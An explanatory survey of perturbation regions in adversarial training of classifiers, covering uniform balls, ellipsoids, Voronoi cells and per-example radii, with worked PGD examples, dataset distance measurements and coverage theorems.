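# Per-example perturbation regions in robust training: ellipsoids, Voronoi cells and adaptive radii

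## Adversarial training and the perturbation region

Adversarial training trains a classifier, usually a neural network, on inputs that an algorithm has altered to make the classifier err. The aim is a model that still gives the correct label after someone changes an input slightly. Every version of the method needs a perturbation region, which is the set of altered versions of an example for which the model should keep the example's label, in training or in testing. Most work uses a uniform ball, meaning a ball of the same size around every example. Researchers have also proposed regions whose shape or size differs between examples.

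*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) revealed that a hardly perceptible change to an image can make a network misclassify it, and that the same change can fool a second network trained on different data. The altered input is called an adversarial example. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates this with two pictures of a panda that look identical to the human eye, only one of which the network labels correctly. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives a formal definition for an input x that the classifier correctly assigns to class c, a measure of distance and a radius ε. An input z is adversarial if it lies within distance ε of x, is a valid input (for images, every pixel value lies between 0 and 1), and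 receives a class other than c.

Such inputs take little computation to find. Training a classifier uses a loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the true label, and this loss has a gradient with respect to each pixel. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method, which adds ε to every pixel whose gradient is positive and subtracts ε from every pixel whose gradient is negative. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) applied this single step with ε = 0.3 to an ordinary network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and accuracy fell from 99.2% to 6.4%.

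### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for model parameters θ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training makes small the average of the worst loss within each example's region. With R(x) for the region around x, the objective is

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over x′ ∈ R(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ]

where y is the true label of x, L is the loss, and E stands for the average over examples. The uniform ball is the special case R(x) = {x′ : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε}, with one norm and one ε for all x. Mądry and colleagues put the objective in this form, with a set S of allowed perturbations. They introduce S "for each data point", but their formula and their experiments use the same S everywhere. Nothing in the objective requires that. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, writes it for an arbitrary set and mentions the ball only as the typical choice.

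Training alternates between the two halves of the formula. For each batch of examples, an inner attack searches R(x) for the x′ with the highest loss under the current parameters. The optimiser then updates θ as if those x′ had been the training data, with their original labels. Danskin's theorem justifies this update. It shows that, under smoothness conditions, the gradient at the worst point can be used to reduce the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues concede that the conditions do not hold exactly for their networks, which are not smooth everywhere, and that their attack finds only an approximate maximum. They rely instead on the observation that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

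Adversarial training works poorly when the inner attack is weak. With large ε, networks trained on fast-gradient-sign examples learned to classify those examples correctly but showed no robustness against a stronger attack.

### One iteration of projected gradient descent

That stronger search is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It takes repeated gradient steps (uphill, in spite of the name, since the attacker wants a higher loss) and returns to the region after each one. How it steps and how it returns both depend on the norm, the measure of a perturbation's length. For a perturbation δ = x′ − x with coordinates δ₁, …, δ_d, the two usual norms are

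‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²)  and  ‖δ‖∞ = the largest of |δ₁|, …, |δ_d|.

With two features, the ℓ2 ball of radius ε is a disc and the ℓ∞ ball is a square with sides of length 2ε. In an ℓ2 ball, moving one coordinate further leaves less room for the others to move, whereas an ℓ∞ ball lets every coordinate move by ε at once. The difference grows with the number of coordinates. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 numbers per image. Shifting all of them by 8/255, the usual ℓ∞ radius, gives a perturbation of ℓ2 length 1.74, while Croce and Hein test ℓ2 models on the same images at radius 0.5.

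In an invented example, the input x = (0.50, 0.50) has true class A. The classifier computes the score s = 3.9 − 3x₁ − 4x₂ and returns A when s is positive and B when it is negative. At x the score is 0.40, so the classifier is correct. The loss is log(1 + e⁻ˢ), and the perturbation region is the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.10. PGD commonly starts at a random point in the region. Suppose it starts at δ = (0.06, 0.01), where the score is 0.18 and the classifier still returns A.

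The gradient of the loss at this point is about (1.37, 1.82). An ℓ2 attack usually steps along the gradient divided by its ℓ2 length. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) also describes this normalisation for the one-step attack. Here the length is 2.28 and the direction is (0.6, 0.8). A step of size 0.10 adds (0.06, 0.08), which gives δ = (0.12, 0.09). This perturbation has length 0.15, so the point has left the disc. Projection replaces it with the nearest point inside. For a disc, this means scaling the perturbation down, here by a factor of 0.10/0.15, which gives (0.08, 0.06). The new input is (0.58, 0.56), with a score of −0.08. The classifier now returns B, so one iteration has produced an adversarial example. Further iterations turn the perturbation towards (0.06, 0.08), the worst point of the disc, where the score is −0.10.

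In the ℓ∞ ball of the same radius, the step uses only the signs of the gradient, here (+1, +1). A step of size 0.05 moves the starting perturbation to (0.11, 0.06). Projection onto the square clips each coordinate separately to [−0.10, 0.10], so the first coordinate drops to 0.10 and the second stays at 0.06. The score at (0.10, 0.06) is −0.14.

Clipping a perturbation to the square gives the nearest point in the region, but shortening it may not. Clipping moves (0.12, 0.09) to (0.10, 0.09), a distance of 0.020. Shortening it along its own direction until it fits the square gives (0.10, 0.075), a distance of 0.025. Shortening gives the nearest point only for the ℓ2 ball. Projecting onto the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ ball takes one line of code, which is part of their appeal. Ellipsoids and Voronoi cells need more work at this step. For images, x′ must also remain in the valid pixel range, a constraint that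 the survey *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) builds into the region itself.

Robey points out that no theorem guarantees that gradient search methods such as PGD find the worst-case perturbation for neural networks. The evidence for PGD is empirical. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five examples from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as a sign that other gradient-based methods would do no better, but later attacks lowered many of the robustness figures that PGD had produced.

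### Measuring the result

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test examples that a model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack within a stated region. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, trained with seven PGD steps in an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale, had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. For the same network and ball, robust accuracy was 56.1% against the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. An attack can miss adversarial examples that exist, so robust accuracy measured with attacks is an upper bound on the true value.

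The margin of an example is its distance to the model's decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes. *DeepFool* (2015) calls this distance the robustness of the classifier at x and defines it as the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the label. In the two-feature case, the margin of x is 0.40/5 = 0.08 in the ℓ2 norm and 0.40/7 ≈ 0.057 in the ℓ∞ norm. Both are below 0.10, which is why both attacks succeeded. A deep network has no such formula for the margin. An attack that succeeds with a perturbation of length r shows that the margin is at most r, but establishing a lower bound requires a proof.

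Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, a set of four attacks whose settings the user does not tune, to make robust accuracies comparable. Two of the attacks are improved versions of PGD that begin with a large step, halve it when progress stalls and resume from the best point so far. One maximizes the ordinary cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a loss that stays the same when all the model's output scores are multiplied by a constant. This invariance helps because very large scores can make the cross-entropy gradient round to zero, which stops PGD even though the classifier is no more robust. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients. An example counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

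The variety of attacks is needed because a defence can resist one and fail against another. One CIFAR-10 defence kept 89.48% accuracy under the cross-entropy version of the attack and 0.00% under the version with the scale-free loss, while the original paper had reported 31.4%. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for 48 of 49 non-randomised models from published defences, and the gap exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them. Adversarial training held up much better. The robust accuracy of the CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues fell from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%.

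Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. Their caution was justified, because Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, automatically assembled other combinations of attacks that improved on the best known evaluation for 29 of 45 leading defences. AutoAttack remains in common use. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes it as a popular benchmark and runs it in ℓ∞ balls of several radii.

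### What a region is for

Researchers use the word "region", or the symbol ε that usually stands for it, for three different purposes, and an argument that is sound for one can fail for another.

Training a model to give the same answer throughout a region around x assumes that every input in the region has the same true label as x. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) makes this assumption explicit with a labelling oracle O, a function that returns the true label of any input, or a "garbage" mark if the input has none. In practice, a panel of people supplies the labels. The length of the smallest perturbation that turns x into a valid member of another class is written ε*(x). A ball around x with a radius of at least ε*(x) therefore contains an input on which the model should change its answer. Unlike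 the margin, which depends on the model, ε*(x) is a property of the task. It varies between examples, so whether a single ε suits a whole dataset needs to be checked on the data.

A perturbation region used for training only has to produce a good model, so it may leave out harmless changes or include points that nobody would test. In *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2019) replace the ball during training with a cell that depends on the neighbouring training examples, without needing an ε. They still use an ε to define robustness, which requires the classifier to be correct at every point within that distance of the surfaces on which they assume the data lie.

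When a perturbation region is used for evaluation, it defines what an attacker may do, and it must be the same for every model being compared. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, treat the region as the rules of a game and argue that a paper motivated by security should base those rules on a real threat. Their example is a pirate who tries to stream a pay-per-view boxing match past an automatic copyright filter. The pirate can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers will accept these changes as long as they can follow the fight. Such changes fall far outside any small ball, so robust accuracy within one would be a poor measure of how well the filter works.

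A model can do well on a robustness test even when some images in the perturbation region should no longer have the original label. Tramèr and colleagues examined an MNIST classifier with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of test images, no ℓ∞ perturbation of up to 0.4 could change its answer. They then altered digits within that bound to change what people see. The model agreed with human labellers on 60% of the images altered by an automated procedure and 12% of those altered by hand. The proof was valid, but the region contained images that people no longer read as the original digit. Human labels are therefore needed to check whether the images in a region keep their original label. Whether the region is useful for training is judged by the model's accuracy on a robustness test chosen independently of that region.

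There are three main alternatives to the uniform ball. The first stretches the ball into an ellipsoid, which allows larger perturbations in some directions than in others. The second derives the region from neighbouring examples. For instance, a Voronoi cell contains the points at least as close to one training example as to any other. The third keeps the ball but gives each example i its own radius ε_i.

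## Checking whether one uniform ball fits the data

The uniform ball takes little compute to project onto and is easy to compare across models, so there is little reason to replace it unless it fits the data badly. Four checks help decide whether it does: overlap between balls of different classes, changes of the true label inside a ball, the share of the surrounding space that the balls cover, and differences between directions. A dataset can pass one check and fail another. For example, at a radius of 0.3, MNIST balls of different classes do not overlap, yet a perturbation within that radius can turn many digits into other digits.

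### Overlap between balls of different classes

*Measuring Adversarial Robustness Using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary* (Kim, Parviainen and Malde, 2020) illustrates overlap with a few points in the plane, including (1, 1) of class A and (2, 1) of class B, which are an ℓ2 distance of 1 apart. With ε = 0.5, the discs around these two points touch only at (1.5, 1), so one classifier can be correct on almost all of both. With ε = 1, each disc contains the other point, so a classifier that returns A throughout the disc around (1, 1) also misclassifies the unperturbed example at (2, 1). Raising robust accuracy then lowers clean accuracy for any model.

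At a radius in between, such as 0.7, neither disc contains the other point, but the discs overlap. A classifier can label both points correctly but cannot be robust at both, because every input in the overlap would need two labels. Whether a uniform radius ε fits the data therefore depends on the distance from each example to the nearest example of another class. If this distance is greater than 2ε for every example, balls of different classes are disjoint. If it is ε or less for some pair, no classifier can be robust at one of the two examples and still label the other correctly.

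Reducing ε removes the overlap but leaves some nearby inputs unchecked. The toy data also include a point at (−2, 1), and setting ε = 0.5 leaves out the ring between radii 0.5 and 1 around it. Kim and colleagues point out that attackers can use this gap, and cite successful attacks on certified models that used large perturbations with little effect on the meaning of the image.

Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019) argue in *Instance adaptive adversarial training* that a common radius is too large for some images and needlessly small for others. They say that balls of different classes overlap in CIFAR-10 at the usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Their examples are a training image of a bird whose ball contains images of deer, and an image of a deer that tolerates much larger changes. In their account, adversarial training loses clean accuracy because it makes the model classify nearby deer as birds.

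In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the ℓ∞ distance from every training image to the closest training image with a different label, using an exact search. They repeated the search from every test image to the training set. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (digits from photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (a nine-class subset of ImageNet).

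| Dataset | Usual radius ε | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Average distance, training to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.479 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.264 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.492 |

Every smallest distance between differently labelled images exceeds 2ε. The two closest CIFAR-10 training images with different labels differ by 0.212, or 54/255, in at least one colour value, so balls around differently labelled training images would stay disjoint up to a radius of about 27/255. These figures exclude a few images. In SVHN, one image appears twice, labelled once as a one and once as a five, and another is noisy and wrongly labelled. In Restricted ImageNet, three images appear twice, with the labels cat and dog, and two others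 are very noisy. In these cases, it makes sense to correct the data before changing the regions.

Yang and colleagues show that if inputs of different classes are always at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class is both accurate and robust to perturbations shorter than r. Such a perturbation leaves an input less than r from its own class and more than r from every other. To confirm that a standard network can represent such a classifier, they trained a network with access to the CIFAR-10 test images, and it reached 100% clean accuracy and 99.99% robust accuracy. These results don't measure how well a network learns from training data alone, but they show that the balls around CIFAR-10's own images don't require conflicting labels.

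Adversarial training without the test images gave 83.5% clean accuracy and 43.5% robust accuracy under ten steps of PGD. The same model was robust on about 93% of the training images, which would have been impossible if many of the training balls had conflicted. Yang and colleagues therefore attribute the loss of accuracy to poor generalization and suggest that better training methods could avoid it.

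Separated classes make robustness possible in principle, but the sample may still be too small to achieve it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that a robust classifier can exist for a task without being learnable from a realistic amount of data. In its construction, the sign of one coordinate always gives the label, so a learning algorithm easily finds a linear classifier with perfect clean accuracy. The remaining coordinates also determine the label, and a robust classifier exists, but so many functions could relate those coordinates to the label that the correct one is hard to learn.

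The example of a bird image with deer images in its ball is compatible with these distances. Balaji and colleagues state that the deer images are not in the training set, while Yang and colleagues measured distances between images in the training and test sets, and say that their results do not establish perfect accuracy and robustness on the whole distribution. Fifty thousand photographs can be far apart even if unsampled images between them have different labels. The measurements do undermine the explanation for lost accuracy. Balaji and colleagues expect the nearby deer to "come along at test time", but no image in the CIFAR-10 test set lies within 0.220 of a training image of another class. Requiring the model to label the whole ball as bird may still worsen its boundary elsewhere, but distances between images cannot settle that claim about training.

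The check has to be repeated for each norm. Two images that are 0.212 apart in the ℓ∞ norm are at least 0.212 apart in the ℓ2 norm, and probably much farther, but this lower bound does not show that ℓ2 balls of radius 0.5 around them are disjoint.

### Perturbations that change the true label

The altered MNIST digits on which people and a certified classifier disagreed come from a wider study by Tramèr and colleagues of images that lie between the sampled ones. Their automated procedure looks for the training image of another class that is closest to a test digit, allowing small rotations and shifts. It then changes the test digit to look more like that image, within the permitted radius. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An altered image counted as a success if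 at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a label other than the original.

In the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.3, 21% of the automated alterations and 26% of the manual ones changed the label. At a radius of 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%. The labels of the unaltered digits did not change. These percentages are lower bounds on the share of digits with a label-changing image in their ball, since a failed attempt does not rule one out. A uniform ball of radius 0.4 is therefore too large for nearly all MNIST digits.

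The separation measurements could not have revealed this, because MNIST training images of different classes are at least 0.737 apart and balls of radius 0.3 around them do not overlap. MNIST digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white, and Tramèr and colleagues suggest that even an infinitely large dataset of this kind might not contain their altered digits. The two results do not conflict, because Yang and colleagues used a radius of only 0.1 for MNIST and the human study had no images at that radius.

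Training on a ball that is too large makes a model worse on these images. An ordinary network matched the human label on 33% of the digits whose label changed under alterations of radius 0.3, while a network trained with PGD at that radius matched it on none. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks at radii from 0 to 0.4 and found that agreement with human labels fell as the training radius grew. A network trained at 0.2 already did worse than an ordinary one on alterations of 0.3 or more, so training at a radius that keeps all labels intact can still make a network worse on larger alterations. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training attack raised agreement, though networks trained at large radii still did worse than the ordinary network.

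For colour photographs there is less evidence, and most of it concerns radii above 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues cite one study where changes of 25/255 reliably misled people about CIFAR-10 images, and another where changes of 32/255 moved images from one class towards another. On ImageNet, a change of 16/255 can make a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, and "shower curtain" is also an ImageNet class. At 8/255 itself, the main evidence is a set of pictures shown by Balaji and colleagues. Many of the images that their method gives small radii are ambiguous to begin with, and these visibly turn into another class at 16/255. A reasonable reading is that the common CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255 preserves most labels but fails for a minority of borderline images. Nobody has measured the size of that minority with a panel of labellers.

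Choosing a better distance does not remove the problem entirely. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the true labels if, for any input, every input with the same label is closer than every input with a different one. With such a distance, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest example would make no mistakes, so finding an aligned distance is as hard as solving the classification task. Any region specified in advance is therefore an approximation, and the useful comparison is between the errors of different regions.

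### How much of the surrounding space the balls cover

Balls small enough to preserve every label can still leave most of the relevant space uncovered. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell introduced a geometric framework for this problem in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018), and their 2019 paper on Voronoi constraints builds on it.

They assume that the inputs of each class lie on a manifold, which is a curve, a surface or a higher-dimensional equivalent. If the manifold has dimension k and the inputs have d coordinates, the codimension is d − k, the number of independent directions that lead off the manifold. For example, if ten quantities, such as pose and lighting, determined every CIFAR-10 image of a cat, the manifold of cats would have dimension 10 and codimension 3,062. An attacker who can start at any point on a manifold and move up to a distance ε in any direction can reach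 every point in a tube of radius ε around the manifold. This tube has all d dimensions even when the manifold has very few.

The decision axis is the set of points whose closest points on the manifolds belong to two or more classes. The reach R is the smallest distance from the data to the decision axis, or half the smallest gap between two classes. If ε is smaller than R, the tubes of different classes are disjoint and a classifier can be correct on all of them. But training uses balls around a finite sample. Let h be the sampling distance, so that every point of the manifolds is within h of a training example of its own class.

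Theorem 2 in the later paper by Khoury and Hadfield-Menell states how small h must be. Their model of adversarial training guarantees the correct label in a ball of radius R around each training example, the largest radius that causes no conflict. A point in the tube lies within ε of its manifold, and therefore within ε + h of a training example of its class. The balls are certain to contain it if ε + h ≤ R, which gives

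h ≤ R − ε.

A nearest-neighbour classifier returns the label of the closest training example. Any example of another class lies at least 2R − ε from the point, so this classifier is correct if ε + h ≤ 2R − ε, which gives

h ≤ 2(R − ε).

With R = 1 and ε = 0.5, a training example within 0.5 of every point of the manifold is sufficient for the balls, and one within 1 is sufficient for the nearest-neighbour classifier. These conditions are sufficient for every manifold, but a sparser sample would be enough for some.

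A factor of 2 in distance becomes a large factor in sample size when the manifold has many dimensions. Theorem 3 quantifies this for two flat, parallel k-dimensional pieces at a distance of 2, so that R = 1. The hardest point to cover lies at height ε above a spot that is h away from the nearest example, so its distance from that example is √(ε² + h²). The balls contain it if this distance is at most 1, so h can be at most √(1 − ε²). The nearest-neighbour classifier needs a distance of at most 2 − ε, which allows h up to 2√(1 − ε). Both limits are necessary and sufficient in this setting.

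The number of examples needed to cover a k-dimensional piece grows as 1/hᵏ. The ratio of the two sample sizes is therefore, up to a constant factor,

(2√(1 − ε) / √(1 − ε²))ᵏ = 2ᵏ / (1 + ε)^(k/2),

and since ε is below 1, this is more than 2^(k/2). For ε = 0.5 the ratio is about 2.7 when k = 2 and about 18,000 when k = 20. It depends on the dimension of the manifold and not on the codimension.

Codimension matters for the covered volume, the subject of Theorem 4. For n training examples and ℓ2 balls of radius ε, the balls fill a share of the tube that is at most of the order of

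(2π / (d − k))^(k/2) · εᵏ · n / V,

where V is the k-dimensional volume of the manifold. The theorem requires ε to be small enough that the tube does not run into itself. The proof divides the largest possible total volume of the balls by the smallest possible volume of the tube. With n fixed, the bound falls to zero as the codimension grows.

For k = 2 the same division gives an exact bound of 2πε²n/(dV). The paper includes an artificial dataset of two squares of side 20, 2 apart, with 450 training examples on a grid. For this dataset, the bound implies that at ε = 1 the balls cover at most 29% of the tube when the codimension is 10 and at most 0.7% when it is 500.

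Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained small networks on these squares with ordinary ball-based adversarial training. They measured accuracy under attack at the centers of the grid cells, the points farthest from the training examples, and averaged it over a range of perturbation sizes. The average fell from 0.94 in codimension 10 to 0.87 in codimension 500, a small drop compared with that of the bound on the covered volume, which fell by a factor of about 42. At these test points, the condition h ≤ √(1 − ε²) gives no guarantee for any ε above zero, because the nearest examples are exactly 1 away.

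The explanation is that the theorems assume nothing about the model outside the balls, where it may return any label. On this dataset, the trained networks evidently extended the right label well beyond the balls. The theorems describe what training on balls can guarantee, but they are a poor guide to how a trained network behaves. The measured averages may also be too high, because they come from the fast gradient sign method and its iterated version, both weaker than AutoAttack.

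The same experiments tested whether more data would remedy poor coverage. Increasing the sample from 450 to 1,682 and then to 6,498 examples improved robustness clearly in low codimension but only slightly in high codimension.

For photographs, nobody knows k, V or the reach, so the covered share cannot be computed. A rough substitute is to compare robust accuracy around training examples and around test examples. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Yang and colleagues, these were about 93% and 44%. Poor coverage would produce such a gap, but other kinds of overfitting would too, so the comparison can suggest poor coverage but cannot confirm it.

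### Differences between directions

An ℓ2 ball allows perturbations of the same length in every direction, so it fits poorly when the classes leave more room for change in one direction than in another. *Supplementary Material for Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues, 2021) gives a two-feature example in which the classes leave room for changes of 0.5 along the first axis and 0.8 along the second, so no single radius suits both. A disc of radius 0.5 avoids the other class, but training with it omits the larger changes that are safe along the second axis. Increasing the radius to 0.8 includes those changes but makes the disc overlap with the other class along the first axis, which reduces clean accuracy.

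Their solution is an ellipse with half-axes 0.5 and 0.8, which has 60% more area than the smaller disc without extending further along the first axis. They write the constraint as two limits, |δ₁| ≤ 0.5 and |δ₂| ≤ 0.8, but these describe a rectangle, whose corners allow both features to change by their maximum amounts at once. The ellipse is the set where (δ₁/0.5)² + (δ₂/0.8)² ≤ 1.

Such differences are common in tables of measurements, where each column has its own meaning. Erdemir and colleagues point out that the usual standardization, which gives every feature a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, does not give the features the same range. It also leaves their correlations in place. In a dataset of German credit applications, loan amount and repayment period have a correlation of 0.62. After standardization, the data spread about twice as far in the direction where both rise together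 as in the direction where one rises and the other falls. A disc allows equal changes in both directions, so it includes applications with a much larger loan and a much shorter repayment period, a combination that rarely occurs. For a table, most of this check consists of computing the features' standard deviations, ranges and correlations.

Direction also matters for images, although they have no columns with separate meanings. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a perturbation of ℓ2 length 19. Random noise of the same length is imperceptible. A model that keeps its prediction under every perturbation of length 19 would still label the pineapple a goldfinch, but changing its prediction under all of them would make it respond to imperceptible noise. The same problem arises in any dataset with small objects, because a short perturbation can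 cover them.

Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) make the same point in the ℓ∞ norm in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, using a photograph of a rose hip. They altered it with noise, motion blur and a change of saturation, and people would still recognise the fruit in each result. A fourth perturbation of the same ℓ∞ length, 240/255, turned the picture into an image of another class. Because the lengths are equal, an ℓ∞ ball around the original contains either all four altered images or none, so no radius separates the first three from the fourth. Muthukumar and colleagues instead measure a perturbation by how far it points towards training images of other classes.

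The lengths in this example are thirty times the usual CIFAR-10 radius. The example shows that a ball cannot describe robustness to blur or heavy noise, which is a sensible aim for a model that has to work outdoors. It is not evidence against a ball of radius 8/255, because all four directions may well be safe within that radius.

The norm determines the ball's shape and affects which decision boundary is most robust. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove this for two classes on concentric spheres. With radii of 1 and 3, the most robust boundary in the ℓ2 norm is the sphere of radius 2, which keeps a distance of 1 from both classes. In 100 dimensions, by their formula, the most robust boundary in the ℓ∞ norm comes within an ℓ2 distance of 0.26 of the inner sphere. A model trained on one kind of ball should therefore not be expected to be robust on another. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell use the result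 to explain why the ℓ∞-trained MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues had only 35% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks in an earlier test.

### What to change when a check fails

Overlap that remains after wrong labels and duplicates are corrected calls for smaller radii, preferably only for the examples involved. The difference between the smallest and the average distance to another class indicates how much could be gained by giving each example its own radius. The average is more than twice the smallest distance in CIFAR-10 but only a third larger in MNIST, so a common radius leaves less of the available room unused in MNIST.

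The radius should also be smaller where labels change inside the ball, but distances between training examples are a poor guide to how small. In MNIST, half the smallest such distance is 0.37, but labels already change at 0.3. In CIFAR-10, the distances seem to have little to do with class. When Yang and colleagues assigned the labels at random, the average distance to an image with a different label barely changed, from 0.479 to 0.476. Human labels are the most direct way to set the radius. Balaji and colleagues use a cheaper substitute, adjusting each radius according to whether attacks on the model succeed.

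If an example can safely be perturbed more in some directions than in others, a ball is the wrong shape for its perturbation region. An ellipsoid suits features with known scales and correlations. For images, the unsafe directions vary from one picture to the next, so the shape has to depend on the example.

Poor coverage is a reason to use regions derived from neighbouring examples, such as Voronoi cells, because they fill the space that balls leave empty between examples. But these regions have the same weakness as the distances used to define them. A cell that extends halfway to the nearest MNIST digit of another class includes perturbations of 0.37 or more, so human labellers need to check its images as they would those in a ball.

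## Defining an ellipsoidal region and projecting onto it

The definition of an ellipsoidal region adds one matrix to that of the ℓ2 ball:

R(x) = {x + δ : ‖Ωδ‖₂ ≤ ε}.

The shape matrix Ω has one row and one column per feature, and setting it to the identity matrix gives the ball. With M = ΩᵀΩ, the constraint becomes δᵀMδ ≤ ε². The region's axes lie along the eigenvectors of M, which are the directions that M stretches without turning. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue (stretching factor) m, the region extends ε/√m from x, so a larger eigenvalue means a shorter axis.

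If Ω is diagonal, the ellipsoid's axes are parallel to the feature axes, and feature i can change by up to ε/Ωᵢᵢ while the others stay fixed. For example, the toy ellipse with half-axes 0.5 and 0.8 has Ω = diag(2, 1.25) and ε = 1. Doubling Ω has the same effect as halving ε, so values of ε are not comparable across different shape matrices.

### Choosing the shape matrix

The simplest way to choose a shape matrix is to set a limit for each feature. Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition*, attacked face recognition models by changing five attributes of computer-generated faces. They inspected many such faces to judge how far each attribute could change before the picture seemed to show someone else. In the image generator's units, the limits were 0.8 for smile, 0.2 for gender, and 0.5 each for pose, age and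 eyeglasses. With M = diag(1/ε₁², …, 1/ε₅²) and ε = 1, these limits become the half-axes of an ellipsoid. The ellipsoid is smaller than the box defined by the same limits. If all five attributes change by the same fraction of their limits, the ellipsoid allows a fraction of at most 1/√5, or about 45%.

Separate limits on each feature don't account for correlations between features. *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues, 2021) includes these correlations by setting M = Σ⁻¹, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. The resulting length √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures a change relative to how much the data vary in that direction. Along an eigenvector of Σ with eigenvalue s, the ellipsoid has a half-axis of length ε√s.

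Loan amount and repayment period in the German credit data have a correlation of 0.62. Once standardized, they have a covariance matrix with eigenvalues 1.62 and 0.38, so the half-axes are 1.27ε and 0.62ε. Raising both features by one standard deviation has a Mahalanobis length of 1.11. Raising one and lowering the other by the same amounts has a length of 2.29, so it uses about twice as much of the allowed radius.

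Erdemir and colleagues compute Σ either from all training data or only from the target class, the class the attacker wants the model to return, such as harmless files. They say the second version has an advantage because it leads perturbations towards the target class. The ellipsoid cannot do this by itself, because it is symmetric and allows −δ whenever it allows δ. The covariance describes the lines along which harmless files vary, but the gradient determines which way a perturbation moves along them.

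If M = UᵀU, the shape matrix has to be Ω = U. Erdemir and colleagues instead write Ω = Uᵀ, which gives the same ellipsoid if U is symmetric but generally a different one if U is triangular, as in the common Cholesky factorization.

To justify the covariance matrix theoretically, they assume Gaussian data. They call an altered example γ-consistent if a zero-mean Gaussian with the class's covariance has a density of at least γ at that example. Their theorem links a shorter Mahalanobis length to a higher density. However, the proof evaluates the density at the perturbation δ instead of the altered example x + δ, so it shows that a short perturbation resembles the natural variation within the class. A malicious file unlike any harmless file can remain so after such a perturbation.

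Two other choices use a diagonal Ω and give larger radii to features that matter more for the classification. The first sets Ωᵢᵢ proportional to 1/|ρᵢ|, where ρᵢ is the correlation between feature i and the label, so a feature with a correlation of 0.5 gets five times the radius of one with a correlation of 0.1. The second replaces ρᵢ with the feature's Shapley value, which is its average contribution to a model's output over the different orders in which features can be added. Both choices assume that attackers will change the features that matter most. But a large change in a highly predictive feature is also more likely to alter the true label, so these weights need checking against the labels more than the other choices of Ω do.

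The last choice is a mask, which excludes features that the attacker cannot change. For example, an attacker who removes the location permission from an Android program that tracks its user's location also disables the program. Erdemir and colleagues describe the mask as an identity matrix with zeros for the fixed features. Used literally as Ω, this matrix would have the opposite effect, because a feature with weight zero does not count towards ‖Ωδ‖₂ and could change without limit. The attack must instead set the perturbation of fixed features to zero, which corresponds to an infinite weight.

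### Matrices for individual examples

Each of these matrices is used for every example, so the region moves with x but keeps its shape and size. The safe directions may differ between examples, however, as they do for photographs. Using a separate matrix for each example would require information about that example's surroundings.

The covariance of the nearest training examples of the same class could define the ellipsoid's shape. However, a full covariance matrix for a CIFAR-10 image has about 4.7 million distinct entries, and K neighbours vary in at most K − 1 directions. A practical version would have to use a diagonal matrix, or a few measured directions with a small fixed radius in all others.

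*USAD* (2026), a method for detecting adversarial inputs, computes each example's covariance matrix differently. It adds Gaussian noise to the input K times and measures how the network's internal features vary across the noisy copies. Large eigenvalues correspond to directions in which these features change strongly. The matrix thus describes how sensitive the model is, but the true label may well stay the same where the model is sensitive, so using the matrix to define a training region would require further evidence.

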